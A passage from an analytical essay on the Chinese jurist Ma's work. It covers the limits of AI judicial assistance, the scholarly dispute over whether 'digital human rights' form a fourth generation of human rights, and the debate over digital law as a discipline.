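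The second half of the article discusses the limits of these systems. Their data are more limited than they appear. The Shanghai guidance on evidence in homicide cases, for example, drew on 591 local cases from 2012 to 2016. People also have to label the data, and they interpret the same facts differently. Ma also doubted that anyone could calculate how to weigh law against compassion in cases such as that of Liao Dan, who forged a hospital's payment stamp to get treatment for his wife's kidney disease and cheated the hospital of more than 170,000 yuan. The court convicted him of fraud but suspended the sentence.

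Ma answers the objection that human judges are black boxes too by arguing that their errors are individual and can be corrected, while a faulty algorithm repeats its error everywhere and is taken to be scientific.

Ma acknowledges with unusual frankness that leaders' instructions may shape the outcome of a case without appearing fully in the file, and that those handling the case often find legal forms that hide the influence. He concludes that algorithms cannot take such factors into account. He does not draw out a worse problem, that a model trained on these judgments will learn to explain political results by legal reasons. This undercuts his earlier confidence in the pooled wisdom of judges.

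Some of his technical doubts are now out of date. The systems he studied needed people to break each case into labelled elements, and he reasonably doubted that anyone could label justice. Large language models can read a whole file and discuss the competing considerations without such labels. His best institutional argument concerns China's four levels of courts, and it applies however capable the software is. If all four levels use the same model, an appeal only submits the same question to the same model again. If each level has its own, someone has to make sure that the models are equally good.

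He concluded that people should make the decisions with AI's assistance, even if the technology improves greatly. In 2018, by contrast, he had seen robots as on their way to becoming legal subjects. Ma kept people at the centre in a December 2023 lecture on AI ethics at Jiangxi University of Science and Technology, where he spoke of the dignity of "digital people" and warned about leaks of personal data. He apparently drew on the film *I, Robot* and the story of Peter Scott-Morgan, a British roboticist who used technology to live with motor neurone disease. He called for better rules, stricter enforcement, protection by the courts and supervision by society, though the university's short report does not explain how that supervision would work.

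The Singapore conference abstract is much less cautious. It appears under Ma's name, but the student biography beneath it is that of You Bohao, a second-year undergraduate at his university, so it is unclear who wrote it. It attributes the development of China's digital courts to central guidance, local experiments and cooperation between officials and academics. Its main examples are Shanghai's tools for assisting judges and Hangzhou's online hearings. It mentions none of the limits from 2020, though an abstract has little room for them. It advises other countries to follow their own legal traditions and not simply imitate the West. The same advice would apply to copying the Shanghai system, because its evidence guidance came from Chinese cases.

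## The disputes over digital human rights and digital law

Unlike his civil society theory, Ma's proposal for digital human rights (数字人权) drew direct and detailed replies. These rights cover data, identity and treatment by algorithms. Ma presents them as a fourth generation of human rights, so part of the dispute is about how to count the first three generations.

The numbering of human rights by generation comes from Karel Vasak, a Czech-born French jurist who proposed it in 1977 while advising UNESCO. Ma's co-author Gong Nan (2024) sets it out in *Четвертое поколение прав человека в умном обществе и трансформация основных конституционных прав* ("The fourth generation of human rights in a smart society and the transformation of basic constitutional rights"). The first generation consists of civil and political rights, such as free speech and the vote, which mainly protect people from the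 state. The second consists of economic, social and cultural rights, such as work and social security, which require the state to act. The third consists of rights that whole peoples hold, such as self-determination and development.

### What Ma added

Ma made his claim in a 2019 article in China Legal Science (中国法学) on the "fourth generation of human rights" in a smart society. The legal theorist Zhang Wenxian had used the term "digital human rights" earlier that year and called these rights the core of a fourth generation. Song Lijue and Ma (2022) made the claim in an English-language journal, in *Identifying the fourth generation of human rights in digital era*.

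A Southeast University digest of research on digital human rights up to June 2021 summarises Ma's argument in four points. First, Ma argues that the information revolution drives the change in human rights. Second, he argues that the logic of rights changes, which Gong explains by saying that the earlier generations of rights dealt with people, property and conduct in the physical world and had almost no concept of data. Third, Ma sees the values behind human rights improving. Fourth, he extends human rights duties from the state to the rest of society, above all to platforms and other companies.

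Gong lists six rights that Ma placed in the new generation of human rights: to control one's data, to know about it, to express it, to have fair access to it, to keep it private and to own it. Earlier generations also include privacy and expression, so the new one must differ from them in some other way.

In the 2019 article, Ma wrote that the natural person had become an "information person" (信息人), who lives in physical and virtual space at once and whose data gradually form an entity of their own. His critics call the idea "digital humanity" (数字人性). In *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障* ("Confirming digital citizens' identity and protecting their rights"), Ma (2023) describes "two humanities", one biological and one digital. He suggests that the change from natural to digital person may be the second great leap in human development, after that from ape to human.

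### Counting generations

Liu Zhiqiang, a professor at Guangzhou University's human rights institute, made the fullest attack in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权* ("Why 'digital human rights' are not a fourth generation of human rights", 2021). He first grants for the sake of argument that digital human rights are human rights, then defines a generation by who holds the rights, who owes the duties and how the two sides relate. Holders may use a right to keep the other side out (defence), make it act (cooperation) or win recognition from it (struggle).

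| | Who holds the rights | Who owes the duties | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | Individuals | The state, other individuals | Defence |
| Second generation | Individuals | The state, companies, other individuals | Defence, cooperation |
| Third generation | Individuals, groups, peoples, states | All of these and the international community | Defence, cooperation, struggle |
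| Digital human rights | Individuals | The state, platforms, other companies | Defence, cooperation |

On this count, digital human rights look just like the second generation. If officials screen databases and blacklist people without proof of guilt, they threaten the presumption of innocence, a first-generation right. If an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race or sex, it threatens the right to work, a second-generation right. Liu accepts that some data rights are new, but because individuals hold them against governments and platforms, he thinks they only add to an existing generation.

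Liu says that a new generation of human rights begins only when all three elements expand at the same time. But in his own account, individuals hold the rights in both the first and second generations, so the second would fail his test too.

Gong uses a different measure, by which digital human rights are new regardless of who owes the duties. Gong's reasons are that their object is data, that people exercise them by digital means, and that they belong to people with digital attributes. This measure is generous, because the telephone also gave people a new medium and new ways to be overheard without creating a need for another generation of human rights.

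### Data and human nature

Liu's more fundamental objection concerns human nature. Human rights are the rights people have simply because they are human, so anyone who proposes a new one has to connect it to what makes someone human. Liu thinks Ma does this by redefining human nature to include data, and he expects three problems. An information person that learned and developed independently of the original person might have rights that conflict with that person's. If humanity consists of features that a computer can copy, such as reason, judgement and emotional skill, then a machine with those features has a claim to human rights. And people who accept a man-made digital humanity will find it harder to object to gene editing on the ground that nobody should manufacture human nature.

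The worry about machines is not far-fetched in Ma's case, since in 2018 he expected robots to become legal subjects.

Liu builds his own foundation on Kant's idea that people are moral beings because they can reason and govern themselves, and on Marx's idea that they develop this capacity only in society. He argues that an account of people based on their data misses their character and temperament, and reduces rights to benefits that people happen to want at the moment.

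A reply could draw on Ma's 2023 article, in which he wants people to keep final responsibility for what machines decide and some areas of life to be kept free from calculation altogether. He also describes the digital citizen as an expression of the natural citizen's will, conduct and relationships. On that reading, the natural and digital citizen are one holder of rights, present in two ways, who cannot come into conflict with her own data. But it is hard to see how the distorted images of a person that companies and agencies hold could express her will.

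Cheng Mai, a colleague at Ma's university, goes further than Ma. In *数字时代“人”之法学概念的调整* ("Adjusting the legal concept of the 'person' in the digital age", 2024), Cheng argues that the law can no longer define a person simply as a rational chooser, because humans seem to be losing their monopoly on reason. Cheng would give more weight to people's emotional needs and abandon a human-centred view of technology, which is close to what Liu feared.

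Lu Pingxin (2024), in *数字时代的“数字人权”之辩* ("The debate on 'digital human rights' in the digital age"), probably raises the harder problem for Ma. Lu uses Marx to distinguish people's essence from their alienation, in which their own products come to dominate them. Ma describes many forms of alienation in digital life, including hidden profiles, an "electronic cage" and citizens who are transparent in one direction only. If turning people into data harms them, it is an odd basis for a right meant to protect them from that harm.

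Ma could drop the idea of a digital human nature and keep most of his list of rights. If a bank refuses a customer a loan because it holds a false profile of her, for example, she has a grievance whether or not humans have a digital nature, because she needs the money and the profile is wrong.

### The constitution and the digital citizen

China's constitution mentions no digital rights, so anyone defending them has to show that the constitution implies them. Article 33 commits the state to respect and protect human rights, and article 38 protects personal dignity. Liu reads the two articles together and derives two tests for an unlisted basic right. The right must express human dignity, which for him means a person's power to make their own decisions. It must also be indispensable to survival and development, at a level that a developing country can afford.

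In his view, only the right to control one's own data passes the dignity test. The others protect ordinary private interests, most of which the Civil Code of 2020 already covers. He says this right could count as a basic right, but two pages later he puts it among the rights that people can live without, behind education, health care, work and housing. He adds that access to education depends on fees, teachers and examinations, none of which is essentially digital. Education was a strange example to choose in early 2021, because Chinese schools had moved their lessons online a year earlier.

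The Civil Code is also a weaker answer than Liu suggests, because many of the disputes are with the state. Ma cites a lorry driver stopped at a checkpoint in Tangshan in April 2021. His satellite tracker had lost its signal, so he could not prove that he had taken enough rest. Officers impounded the lorry and fined him 2,000 yuan. Private law offers little help against an authority that treats missing data as proof of an offence. But the driver needed a chance to explain himself before being punished, and administrative law can guarantee that without a new human right.

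Gong responds to the constitutional objection by proposing to rebuild the list of basic rights. Gong argues that most constitutions still reflect the second industrial revolution, and that digital life will change the rights they contain to personality, property, communication and work. Ma bases his response on citizenship. He calls the exclusion of digital citizens "systemic detachment" (机制性游离) because it comes from the normal operation of digital systems. His best example is automated administration. Software is supposed to replace both the official and the citizen with neutral calculation, but the agency decides how to turn the rules into code, so the software mainly replaces the citizen. He thinks the "data cage" that reformers wanted for officials now confines the public instead.

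He proposes to amend the law on identity cards and widen the constitutional meaning of "citizen" to include a person's digital identity. Citizens would have a right not to be identified through data analysis unless a statute allowed it. They could speak and take part in public affairs without their real names. They could also challenge particular automated decisions, and courts would have the algorithms audited. These proposals are much more precise than the six rights of 2019.

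But Ma also wants a single trusted system for verifying digital identity, and he counts a platform launched by the Ministry of Public Security and other bodies as progress towards it. Such a system works against the right to remain unidentified. Scattered accounts give a person some protection because they are hard to link, and a single identity system makes linking them far easier.

### What depends on the word "generation"

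Liu returned to the subject in 2022 with an article that named Ma in its subtitle. In 2024 Song and Zhao sorted the scholars involved into supporters, opponents and a middle group, which accepts digital human rights as a new type of right but sees them as developing from existing rights.

The middle group has the stronger argument, because very little law depends on the word "generation". Vasak's scheme is a classification, and a right gains no legal force from a higher number. Even Gong concedes that the third generation is still disputed and that most of it has no official status. Constitutional recognition would matter more, though less in China than in many countries, because Chinese courts cannot strike down statutes that violate the constitution. *A Further Study of the Deconstruction and Inquiry of "Digital Human Rights"* similarly argues that a right's generation is irrelevant unless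 the right follows from the original attributes of human beings.

Lu thinks the scheme does harm, because sorting rights into batches hides how they work together. Freedom drives new technology and brings the risk of alienation. Political rights let people resist alienation, and social rights protect those who lose out. Lu therefore expects the existing system to cope.

The label does have political uses. Gong hopes that a fourth generation of human rights will give non-Western countries a voice they lacked in a scheme modelled on European history. *论数字人权话语权的国际格局及中国路径选择* (2024; "The international landscape of discourse power in digital human rights and China's path") treats digital human rights as an area where states compete to write global rules, and recommends ways for China to gain influence there. These uses explain why someone might want a fourth generation, but they don't show that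 there is one. They also give governments a motive to prefer the newest rights to the oldest, which mostly limit governments.

Narrower rights can be proposed without calling them digital human rights. *论“数字化生活权”及其义务谱系* (2024; "The 'right to digital life' and its duties") proposes a right mainly for people whom technology has left behind. It covers connection to the network, freedom online and fair access to information. The state would have to provide practical help and equal opportunities, while the moral duties of large platforms would gradually become legal ones. For example, an old man who could not use a hospital's app-only booking system would at least know who had a duty to help him.

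### Rights as limits on social systems

Most of this debate concerns what digital human rights do for the individual. In *Digital Human Rights from the Perspective of System Theory*, Weng Zhuangzhuang and Li Donglin (2024) object that both sides ignore what the rights do for society as a whole. They draw on the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who described modern society as a set of systems, such as politics, the economy, science and law, each with its own logic. These systems deal with people only in particular roles, such as voter, buyer or patient.

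Weng and Li see a digital human right as a right to take part in digital communication in such a role. This right makes taking part easier and stops systems from expanding too far. They would divide it by field, with separate rights for politics, the economy, science and art.

A rule that bars hospitals from selling patients' records to insurers protects medical care as well as the patients, because people who fear their insurer stop telling their doctors the truth.

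Wu Dezhi (2024), in *数字人权再反思* ("Rethinking digital human rights"), starts from the same theory and rejects a fourth generation of human rights. Wu argues that digital technology has strengthened the structure of industrial society without fundamentally changing it, so rights still serve to keep each system within its limits. Wu distinguishes a general right of internet access, which gives people access to all the systems, from special rights that protect their bodies, minds and social roles.

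This approach avoids Liu's objection about human nature, since a social role needs no digital essence. It is also close to Ma's 2001 theory, in which the rule of law reaches its limits where the state or civil society overwhelms the other. Its weakness is that it makes a person's right depend on how useful that right is to society. If medicine could work perfectly well while hospitals sold everyone's records, the theory would give patients less reason to object, though most would still think they had reason to.

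### Is digital law a discipline?

According to Song and Zhao's survey, Ma argued in his 2022 article 数字法学的理论表达 ("The theoretical expression of digital law"), also in China Legal Science, that digital law is what modern law becomes as it adapts to the digital age, with a theory and values of its own. He did not regard it as a supplement to modern law or a new branch of it. The survey cites five of Ma's works and lists his 2022 book 数字法治概论 ("Introduction to the digital rule of law") among the leading books in a field that still has few of them.

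Sun's counts show that there is plenty of research, and it has spread well beyond the early work on courts. According to Song and Zhao, scholars took up privacy, platforms and algorithms while China was drafting its Civil Code and its Personal Information Protection Law. Scholars added data ownership and data trading after the party leadership named data as a factor of production in 2019.

In a 2024 article, Song Weizhi argues that digital law has not really arrived. He says the field has no distinct problems, because the problems it studies are essentially technical and lawyers can deal with them by improving existing theory. He also says it has no theory of its own, because it stays within the traditional framework of power and offers nothing that reaches beyond the technology. For him, "digital law" is a vague name for the settings in which people use technology. He accepts that society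 may well be digital, but considers this one of many ways to look at it, which legal scholars don't have to adopt.

Ma's best candidate for a new theory is probably "computational justice" (计算正义), which he sets out in the article on digital citizens. He argues that industrial societies mainly asked how to distribute status, wealth and opportunity fairly, while a digital society has to ask what data anyone may process, for what purpose and how far. Suppose an agency's software refuses a widow housing benefit because of her shopping records. Ma would ask whether the agency may use those records at all, a good question that older theories of distribution rarely raise. But whether she should get the benefit is still a question of distribution. Ma has added to the theory of justice without replacing it, so Song Weizhi is mostly right on this point.

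The charge that the field has no problems of its own is weaker. Sun replies that the critics judge digital law against mature disciplines, which have a code, settled principles and a separate method, and then fault it for being young. Many accepted branches of law have no single code either. Most of the critics also admit that there is a group of problems around data, algorithms and platforms, but call them technical settings. A leak of personal information can lead to a civil suit by the victim, a regulatory penalty for the company and criminal charges against the worst offenders, so a lawyer who has studied only one of these areas of law will give the victim poor advice.

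But Sun defends a smaller claim than Ma's. He wants a new subject within law, while Ma expects law as a whole to become digital law. Sun thinks it an exaggeration to say that digital technology overturns traditional legal theory. Private law still rests on the free choice of the parties, and criminal courts still may not punish acts that no statute forbids.

Song and Zhao sympathize with Ma's larger ambition but think it is a long way off. They distinguish research that applies technology to legal work, research on the legal problems that technology creates, and research that rebuilds the basic concepts of law. Most Chinese work falls into the first two groups, and they expect this to last. They also find that practice is often ahead of scholarship. Companies that deal in data already have their own rules about who owns it and who shares the profits, and some of these rules are very different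 from what scholars have proposed.
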